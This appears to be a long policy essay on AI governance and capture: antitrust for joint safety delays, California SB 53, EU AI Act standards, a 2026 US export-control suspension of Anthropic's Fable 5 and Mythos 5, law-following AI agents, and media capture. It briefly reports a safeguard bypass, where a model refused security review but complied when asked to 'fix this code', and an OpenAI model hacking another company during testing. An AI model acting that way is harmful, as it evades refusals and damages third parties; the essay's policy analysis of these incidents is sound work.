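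A developer might want to delay a release for more testing, but only if its rivals did too. Suppose three months of extra testing would cost a developer $300 million in sales if all its rivals also waited, but $1 billion if it waited alone and customers went elsewhere. If it thinks the testing is worth $500 million, it would agree to a joint delay but would not wait by itself. If all the leading developers are in this position, none of them waits, although each would prefer that they all did.

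But the same agreement would also suit developers who care nothing for safety and want to keep selling their old models, and customers would see the same delay whatever the developers' motive.

A few days later, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He described the regulations as barriers to entry that would protect the companies from challenge. He was giving his personal views and did not name Anthropic. The phrase most often attached to the dispute, "moat-digging", meaning that established companies are trying to keep rivals out, comes from the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which attributes it to the administration. Law360 also describes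 the exemption the companies sought as broad, while Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

Other critics thought a waiver was unnecessary. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to talk about safety and had been working together for several weeks. Antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity.

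Lehane and the experts are probably right about sharing test results or reports of attacks. But a coordinated slowdown requires companies to agree on when to release a model, which is much legally riskier. The case for a waiver is therefore strongest for a joint delay and weakest for a standards body. If a government agency ordered everyone to wait, competitors would not need to agree, so Amodei's agency would remove most of the need for his waiver.

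American courts have given self-regulators some protection from antitrust suits when a federal agency closely supervises them. When the draft executive order stalled, the Standards Authority lost its best route to that protection. The accord commits its six signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but a president's signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. Ferguson, one of the officials who could bring a case, is now also a vice chair of the task force that follows up the accord, so he will know what the companies are doing.

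Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with these companies, so it would have reason to complain even about a good standard. But it is also not in the group designing the Standards Authority, and it may one day need a certificate from an auditor the authority approved.

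### California enforces what companies promise

While federal plans stalled, California already had a binding law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's proposal. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

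The law leaves most control with the developer, which writes its own tests and decides what result would stop a release. It must say how far it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to hire any. California can't refuse a release. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under these rules, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

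In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Publishing the frameworks limits this to some extent, because journalists and rivals can compare them.

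Private citizens can't sue under these safety rules. The plaintiffs in a class action over an OpenAI model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face instead alleged a breach of the state's computer-fraud law, according to Duball.

SB 53 handles its threshold more openly than the federal schemes. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides. Developers and their rivals can all lobby over that decision, and they will know when it happens. It would be hard to use the law to keep out a competitor, because it grants no approval that anyone could withhold.

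### Europe's standards and notified bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, whoever writes the technical standards decides in practice much of what the law requires. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for sorting job applications, must meet broad legal requirements on matters like accuracy and human oversight. If it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has requested and formally recognised, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

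That job fell to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies have good reasons to be there, since their engineers know what a developer can measure. They can also afford to send someone to years of meetings, which a consumer group often can't.

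Committee membership is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because members such as a hospital supplier and a maker of general AI models may want opposite things, and the committee has to reach broad agreement. The Commission can also refuse to recognise a standard, or write its own specifications if the committee fails to deliver one.

The committee missed its deadlines, and the lack of standards became the main official reason for delaying the law. EU lawmakers moved the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. An industry that helps write a standard gains time to comply whenever the standard is late, though I know of no evidence that companies slowed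 the committee on purpose.

Notified bodies have a limited role under the Act because most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems may check their own products. The main exception is biometric identification, where a company that doesn't fully apply harmonised standards must use a notified body. The notified body that already checks a medical device also checks any AI inside it, as with HealthVCF. The company generally chooses its notified body and pays the fees, as the implant maker PIP did. National authorities approve and monitor notified bodies, and the Act requires a way to appeal against the bodies' decisions.

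Frontier models follow a separate route that involves no notified body. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can add others. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from industry and civil society. The code generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Meta declined to sign it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, restrict a model, or order it off the EU market. Developers can challenge those decisions in the EU's courts. No American plan in the table has yet given anyone comparable power.

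### What these bodies could do to a rival

Neither the accord nor the Standards Authority, as its founders have described it, could stop a competitor from releasing a model. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, and the authority has no announced power over anyone. But if insurers, banks or government buyers started asking for a report from an approved auditor, a developer without one would lose those customers.

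The cost of certification would favor large companies. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the leading developers also already have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires. An authority could reduce the burden on small companies by basing fees on revenue, or by exempting those whose models pose little risk.

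A private standard can also exclude a rival's product directly. In 1980 the largest American maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private electrical code that many states adopted as law. It and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. The plastic manufacturer sued under antitrust law and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. A broad waiver could take away that remedy, which is a better reason to keep any waiver narrow than Ferguson's general suspicion.

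The body Hassabis proposes would gain much more power once its tests became compulsory, because a developer that failed them would lose the American market. The proposal includes no route of appeal, so a developer that thought a test unfair would have to rely on whatever recourse the overseeing agency or the courts allowed. A delay of even a few months can make a developer that is behind miss its best chance to catch up. A deadline for decisions and a second test by evaluators unconnected to the first ones would make it harder to use the process against a competitor.

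Open-weight developers let anyone download and modify their models, so users can strip out the safeguards. This creates a problem that fair procedures won't solve. If the certifying body tests a model with its safeguards in place, it may approve something dangerous. Testing without them probably gives a more accurate picture of the risk, but an open model may then fail where an equally capable closed one passes, which favours the companies that sell closed models. Open-source representatives with seats on the board could argue about which test to use, but they might not get the one they want.

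None of these bodies could recall an open model either. Amodei's agency might reverse the release of a closed model by ordering the company to switch it off, but copies of an open one would stay on users' computers. If the developer were foreign, an American authority could stop American cloud companies and businesses from offering the model, but people elsewhere could keep using it. A ban on Chinese open models would be more direct and would not require tests or auditors. The White House was considering one in August, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies, according to Hess.

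## How governments can use permits and legal rulings to hold power

A government can use approvals to pressure a company even if no government body certifies the company's products. One business may need an export licence, merger approval and a permit for a data centre, all from officials who answer to the same president. Where the law doesn't fix the timing of these decisions, an official can offer a faster decision in exchange for something unrelated, such as a donation or an end to public criticism.

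### What a week of delay is worth

Suppose that each week of delay costs a company $30 million, and that an official can approve its product in two weeks or find lawful reasons to take twelve. Slow approval would cost the company $300 million more than quick approval, so it gains from trading any favour that costs it less than that for a quick decision. The official gives up almost nothing in the exchange.

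A deadline works better than a lawsuit, which doesn't shorten the delay much. If a lawsuit costs $10 million and has an even chance of forcing approval after eight weeks, the expected delay falls only from twelve weeks to ten.

| Company's protection | Expected delay if it refuses the favour | Cost of refusing | Most that the favour is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 weeks | $360 million | $300 million |
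| Lawsuit | 10 weeks | $310 million | $250 million |
| Automatic approval after four weeks | 4 weeks | $120 million | $60 million |

The drawback of automatic approval is that a dangerous product gets through whenever the reviewers are slow.

An official who can delay a company's permits may be able to influence it without ever doing so. A company that would lose $300 million from a delay, and sees a 20% chance of one if it annoys the government, would give up as much as $60 million to avoid the risk. It might drop a lawsuit or cancel a critical speech without being asked, and investigators would then find neither a demand nor a delay. One public example can make the threat more credible. If watching a rival suffer raises the company's estimate to 40%, it would give up as much as $120 million to stay on good terms.

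### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before the release. Officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them its plans, according to reporting by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

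Three days later, at 1 pm, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions, according to a source who spoke to Axios, cited in Demir (2026), *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

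The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the new models. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised business customers to find every internal tool that called the new models.

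Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

The order's legal basis was weak in at least two places. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who asks Fable a question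 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

The government could argue that access may leak the technology over time, because a foreign company can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but this second argument would more easily justify controlling particular answers than banning all foreign users.

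### Security measure or retaliation

The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed controls only after it refused.

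Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. In later tests, it found that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and came to a similar view. She said that Fable had refused to review code for security problems but had complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Moussouris thought this should never have triggered an export control.

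Officials could not have known all of this on the first afternoon. Fable and Mythos share a model, so a complete bypass would have given the public a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a bypass that worked broadly. Even thezvi, who ridiculed the evidence, thinks that the White House needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency and that Anthropic should have complied when first asked. These points justify a short suspension much better than an 18-day one.

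Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a decision Anthropic was fighting in court. Critics, including Brown (2026) in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought the June order looked like revenge for the same refusal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

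Some evidence points the other way. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and within two weeks the government was also restricting OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. The motive remains uncertain, but even if it was entirely about security, the episode could make other companies more cautious, because they saw a firm that had defied the Pentagon lose its best product in an afternoon.

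### The terms of the release

Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Anthropic could then supply Mythos to more than 100 listed American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

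In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power. It also added a filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

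These concessions all concern security, and the published terms don't mention surveillance or weapons, so the episode is poor evidence that officials extracted an unrelated favour. It does show how much a company may concede before any court has tested an order. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the government's ability to switch off the company's products threatened that plan.

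OpenAI yielded to government pressure without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, to about 20 partners the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview, and Lutnick had phoned him to warn against going ahead before more agencies agreed. Compliance with the June executive order on early access was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Altman said publicly that he didn't object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", The Straits Times reported.

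A government that decides who can use an AI model also gains leverage over companies that don't make AI. A bank on the approved list could use Mythos to find security flaws in its software, while a competitor off the list could not, so both had a reason to please whoever kept the list. Foreign governments were in a similar position, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

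Congress could replace these improvised controls with a process that has standards and deadlines, as both Rozenshtein and Anthropic want. Two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI model hacked another company during testing (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). A statute could still give officials wide discretion if it allowed a shutdown for any "unacceptable risk" and let them define the term.

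### Who decides what is lawful

For 18 days, the Commerce Department's own interpretation of "export" applied. Most legal disputes within a government begin this way, when an official acts on a legal view that nobody outside the government has tested.

In the United States, the government's own lawyers are often the first to judge whether its actions are legal. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. A February 2025 executive order also requires federal employees, including those at independent agencies, to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. This keeps agencies consistent, but it leaves an agency lawyer who thinks an order is illegal with no separate authority to rely on.

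Courts have the final say, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But they are slow, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary grounds for review. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over the Fable order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The order had lasted 18 days, and an order that short can achieve its purpose before a judge considers whether it was legal.

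Independent agencies are meant to offer a view that the president doesn't control. In March 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging any misconduct. The law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. The administration asked the court to abandon the limit in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In September 2025 the justices let the removal take effect while they considered the case, and at the December hearing most of them sounded ready to side with the president.

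Supporters of letting presidents remove commissioners argue that it makes agencies accountable to voters, who can punish a president for what an agency does but can't vote out a commissioner. They add that an agency that answers to nobody may end up serving the industry it regulates. Opponents argue that Congress gave commissioners fixed terms so that they could refuse a president's demands. If the president can dismiss them for refusing, the White House can bargain with every permit and investigation they control.

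The power to dismiss the SEC's commissioners would matter most for AI if the SEC oversaw a new AI watchdog, as the Treasury-backed plan proposed. A president with that power could influence the watchdog through the commissioners. The accounting board is already exposed to such influence, because in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that let the SEC dismiss the board's members only for good cause.

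State governments are another separate authority, since a president can't dismiss a governor. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried to curb those laws by executive order instead. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to make states ineligible for some federal broadband money if it judged their laws too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the federal government can pressure a state waiting for a grant much as it can pressure a company waiting for a licence.

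Developers reasonably object to facing fifty sets of state rules, and California's rules can in practice bind companies nationwide, though voters in other states had no say in them. A federal law that replaced state rules with a national standard would answer that objection. A law that overrode state rules without setting a standard would remove California's reporting duties and put nothing in their place. Either law would leave fewer officials able to act when the federal government chose not to.

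### AI agents that obey the law

Officials have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI agents that obeyed every order could remove this check. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building agents that refuse to break the law even when ordered to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and think they are most dangerous in government, where an official could use them to spy on opponents or detain people illegally. Their proposal would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights.

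The proposal works best where the law is clear. An agent told to forge a court order should refuse, and hardly any lawyer would disagree. The Fable letter is a harder case because its legal basis was disputed. Rozenshtein thought it plausible, while Harvard Law Review described it as a considerable stretch. If Lutnick had asked an agent to draft the letter, the agent would have needed some way to choose between these views.

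An AI system designed to obey the law could defer to the government's lawyers on what the law means, but if they answer to the president, obeying the law amounts to obeying the president. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which is more independent but relies on guesses about questions no court has decided. Or it could apply an interpretation its developer trained into it, in which case a private company would be deciding what the government may do.

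A threshold for refusing would help. An agent could refuse when it was, say, 95% sure that a court would find an action illegal, and otherwise comply while recording its doubts for an inspector or judge. Under that rule, an agent would probably have drafted the Fable letter, but its recorded doubts might have helped a court later. The threshold would do little against a government that first changed the law or filled the courts with allies. Someone must also check that the agents still follow the rule after each update, and that person would be another target for capture.

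### Dividing authority over AI

In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), Allison Stanger objects to any single centre of control, public or private. In August the government sent a handful of companies its rules for early access, which it does not plan to publish. Stanger compares this to China, where a state agency reviews models and negotiates the real terms privately with a few national champions. Stanger proposes a federation of local AI systems run by libraries and other civic groups. A first network of 100 to 150 institutions would cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion over three years. These systems would give people an alternative if a company or government cut them off, but they wouldn't settle who may stop a dangerous frontier model.

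Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet also favour spreading authority, by applying the separation of powers and federalism to AI (*The Digital Gorilla*, 2026). A simple calculation shows why this could work for shutdown orders. Suppose an office would order a politically motivated shutdown 10% of the time it had the chance, and a justified one 90% of the time it was needed. If two of three such offices had to agree, and each judged independently, political shutdowns would go ahead only about 3% of the time and justified ones about 97%. If the heads of the offices all answered to the same president, the figures could return to 10% and 90%, however many offices there were.

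Agreement takes time, which matters if attackers are already using a model against hospitals or power stations. One compromise would let a single office suspend a model for 72 hours. The suspension would then lapse unless an independent body or a court had confirmed it. For Fable, that deadline would have fallen on 15 June, the day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

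Dividing authority can also give officials more leverage over permits. If a developer needs approval from three offices, any one of them can hold up the release and ask for something in return. If all three must instead agree to block a model, an official who wants a favour has to win over the other two. Requiring a separate licence from each of fifty states would multiply the problem. States that instead enforced published rules in court would not add to it, because none could delay a release simply by failing to answer. Developers would still face different rules in different states, and would often have to follow the strictest one everywhere.

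## How control of news outlets protects those in power

An official who trades permits for favours, or a regulator that goes easy on a company, has little to fear as long as nobody outside hears of it. Voters, legislators and even judges mostly learn about such failures from the news. The public knows that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models only because a source told Axios about it. Someone who has captured a regulator or a court therefore has a strong reason to want to control the press as well.

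### The price of silencing every outlet

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, asked when a government can buy the silence of a press that is legally free. In their model, several outlets hold proof that the incumbent is bad, and each can either publish it or take a payment to keep quiet. Outlets that publish share the audience equally. If all the others are silent, an outlet that speaks gains the whole audience, so none will accept less than the whole audience is worth. With n outlets, an audience worth a, and silence worth r to the incumbent, capture pays only if

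n × a ≤ r

Suppose a damaging story would bring in $10 million, split among the outlets that publish it, and silence is worth $45 million to the government. If five outlets all published, each would earn $2 million. But silencing them would cost $10 million each, because an outlet that published alone would earn the full amount. The total of $50 million is more than silence is worth. If two of the outlets merge, silencing the remaining four costs $40 million, so the government gains by doing it. This happens even if the merged company is no friendlier to the government than its two halves were. Buying only some of the outlets is pointless in the model, because a single report informs every voter.

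The condition assumes that everything the government spends reaches the owner, but some is usually lost, as in Laffont and Tirole's model of bribed regulators. If only half reaches the owner, the government must spend twice as much to silence each outlet.

| Independent outlets | Share of spending that reaches owners | Cost of silencing all | Does capture pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | All | $50 million | No |
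| 4 | All | $40 million | Yes |
| 4 | Half | $80 million | No |
| 2 | Half | $40 million | Yes |

A government can more easily reward news owners who have other businesses, because it can give those businesses tax breaks, contracts or merger approvals. Besley and Prat give the example of Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers until 2003 and stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. A government can also reward outlets with access, such as an exclusive interview. This also works best when there are few outlets, because an interview given to every outlet is worth little.

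The number of outlets that can survive depends on how much it costs to run one. If the press has an even chance of finding proof, the outlets can expect to share $5 million. That is enough for ten outlets if each costs $500,000 to run, and silencing all ten would cost the government $100 million. If each costs $1.25 million, only four can survive, and the government can afford to silence them all.

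Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in these countries. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't interpret it as causal. The effect could also run the other way, because a ruler who stays in office longer has more time to concentrate the press.

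### Why cheap publishing protects less than the model implies

Several of the model's assumptions fail online. If they held, the internet would have made the press almost impossible to buy, since anyone can now publish for next to nothing.

If one report is enough to inform everybody, a government that wants to suppress a story has to pay off every outlet that might run it. Online, however, a story can be published and still reach hardly anyone, because social feeds, search results and increasingly AI assistants determine what people see. A government that can influence those few channels doesn't need to pay thousands of websites.

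An outlet that breaks a story no longer gets the whole audience, because rivals rewrite the story within minutes. The platform where people read it also keeps much of the advertising money. If an exclusive is worth $1 million to an outlet rather than $10 million, buying the silence of five outlets costs $5 million rather than $50 million.

In the model, all outlets find the same proof, and none can invent any. Besley and Prat then let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. In that version, the government pays only the outlets with the most reporters, because the others never find the hard stories. A thousand sites that comment on other people's reporting therefore add very little to n. Besley and Prat still assume that outlets can't invent proof. This assumption matters a great deal online, where a government can leave a true story alone and bury it under false ones.

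The internet also lets a source post a damaging document from abroad, and no government can pay off every stranger who might copy it. Whether buying silence has become cheaper overall probably depends on the kind of story. A leaked document that needs no explanation is hard to suppress, but it is much easier to stop an investigation that needs six reporters for a year to establish a pattern, because few newsrooms can afford the work.

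### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, made many of them sign receipts, and filmed the meetings so that he could threaten them later. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records, mostly from 1998 to 2000, to compare how much he paid each group.

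| Whom he bribed | Total per month | Typical bribe per month | How many he needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television channels | Over $3 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three biggest | All the widely watched ones |
| Members of Congress | Under $300,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Enough for a majority |
| Judges | About $250,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court |

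The judges' total is a guess because their records are incomplete, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than ten to one.

The explanation for the gap is close to Besley and Prat's. Montesinos could replace a greedy politician with a cheaper one, and he bought only 17 of the 69 opposition members. He needed every major channel, because any one of them could expose him on its own. McMillan and Zoido also consider a simpler explanation, that television owners were too rich to be swayed by a few thousand dollars. Wealth may explain part of the difference, but the channels were heavily in debt, which made their owners more willing to take his money.

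Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month. In return, the channel let him review each day's news before it aired and promised to broadcast nothing about candidates without his written approval. Baruch Ivcher, who previously controlled the channel, had been less cooperative and later said he had turned down $19 million. In 1997 his channel reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents. The government then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. This disqualified him as an owner because foreigners could not legally own a channel, and a judge friendly to the government gave control to minority shareholders.

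Corrupt judges and corrupt television executives protected each other. A court controlled by those in power gave them control of a television channel, and once they controlled the other channels too, honest judges had nowhere to expose their corrupt colleagues.

Montesinos left one cable channel, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, cared about its reputation and may have been impossible to bribe. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly showed a video of Montesinos paying an opposition congressman to change sides. The bribed channels soon broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

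This both supports and limits the model. One free outlet did bring the government down, but *El Comercio* and other independent papers had criticised it for years without doing so. Montesinos dismissed them because they sold too few copies. Control of the large outlets seems to have protected him from reports that people could doubt or never saw, until a film appeared that nobody could explain away. An official caught on video today could at least claim that AI had generated the footage.

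The bribes show what Montesinos feared, which may differ from what could have hurt him. Controlling the media does not guarantee that a leader will stay in power, as Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary's 2026 election showed.

### What owners do to votes and local news

Evidence from the United States shows the effect of a change in news supply more directly. Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative channel Fox News in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, partly depending on when they had signed a contract, so people in some towns could watch it while people in neighbouring towns could not. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared election results in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by 2000.

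Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. That is about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. The towns that got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans before it existed, so an earlier trend probably does not explain the difference.

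DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the audience includes everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% if it includes only people whose viewing diaries showed at least half an hour of watching. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition limits a channel's influence even when nobody is bribing outlets to stay silent.

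A Democrat was president when Fox News spread, so the channel was helping the opposition party. The study is good evidence that a slanted outlet can shift votes, but it doesn't test whether controlling the news protects people already in office.

The Sinclair Broadcast Group, a right-leaning company, buys existing local television stations across the United States, whereas Fox News added a new channel. Sinclair sends its stations segments that they must broadcast. In September 2017 it bought 14 stations from Bonten Media. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain compared these stations with competitors in the same markets, as part of an analysis of 7.4 million transcript segments from 743 stations.

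After the purchase, the share of airtime on national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of its average level. Local politics, which averaged 12.6% of airtime, lost about 1.5 points. Political coverage moved to the right by about one standard deviation, a large shift for local news. The stations gained no viewers and may have lost a few, so the new owner explains these changes better than a shift in public taste does.

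Sinclair had a financial motive as well as a political one. A national segment is cheap because Sinclair can show it on all its stations, while a report on a city council is useful in only one place. Coverage of scandals involving President Trump also rose, by about as much as coverage of foreign policy, whereas a company that only wanted to protect him would have cut that coverage.

Public officials may notice when local reporting declines, whatever the motive for cutting it. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2025) used 8.5 million news stories to study how Sinclair's purchases of local stations affected the police. They compared towns that the stations had often covered with towns in the same markets that the stations had always ignored, since only the first group had coverage to lose.

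After Sinclair bought them, stations cut their crime reporting on the towns they covered by about a fifth. The share of violent crimes that police cleared, usually by making an arrest, stayed flat in those towns but rose in towns the stations ignored, a relative fall of 3.3 percentage points for the covered towns. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi think that when crime is in the news less often, residents worry about it less and police feel less pressure to solve it. They also found that the stations reported less on police misconduct, which is a closer example of silence protecting an institution.

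### CBS News and CNN under one owner

On 6 October 2026 Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery for about $110 billion, including debt. The combined company, called Skydance, owns CBS News and CNN. David Ellison is its chairman and co-chief executive. His father, Larry, co-founded Oracle, a large supplier of computing power to AI developers. Larry Ellison's fortune supported the purchases of Paramount and Warner, and he is a financial backer and adviser of President Trump, according to NPR's *Paramount makes concessions to salvage $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery deal* (2026).

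Both purchases needed federal approval. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, let Skydance buy Paramount, which then owned CBS but not CNN. A few weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over the editing of *60 Minutes*, the main CBS news programme. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called the lawsuit baseless and the settlement an invitation to target other outlets.

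Trump said in December 2025 that it was "imperative" for CNN to change hands. The Justice Department had cleared the Warner deal by June 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the department of "just picking winners and losers" in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026).

This sequence looks like an exchange of favours, but it doesn't prove one. Paramount said that competition authorities in nearly 70 jurisdictions had approved the Warner deal. Most of those authorities had no stake in how CNN covers Trump, so their approval is evidence that the merger was acceptable on competition grounds. But it is weak evidence about political influence, which wasn't their job to assess.

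Twelve states sued in July to stop the merger, and soon won an agreement that it would not close before June 2027 unless a court ruled first (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger*). Their lawsuit concerned films and cable prices, and so did most of the settlement they reached on 21 September. The company did not have to sell any channels, but it promised at least 30 films a year, $1.5 billion of extra spending on American productions over five years, and a $47.5 million fund for workers harmed by the merger.

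Besley and Prat argued twenty years earlier that merger reviews should ask whether a deal makes it easier for a government to influence the news. They also reported that competition authorities often avoid the question, partly because the effect is hard to measure and partly to protect their independence from politicians.

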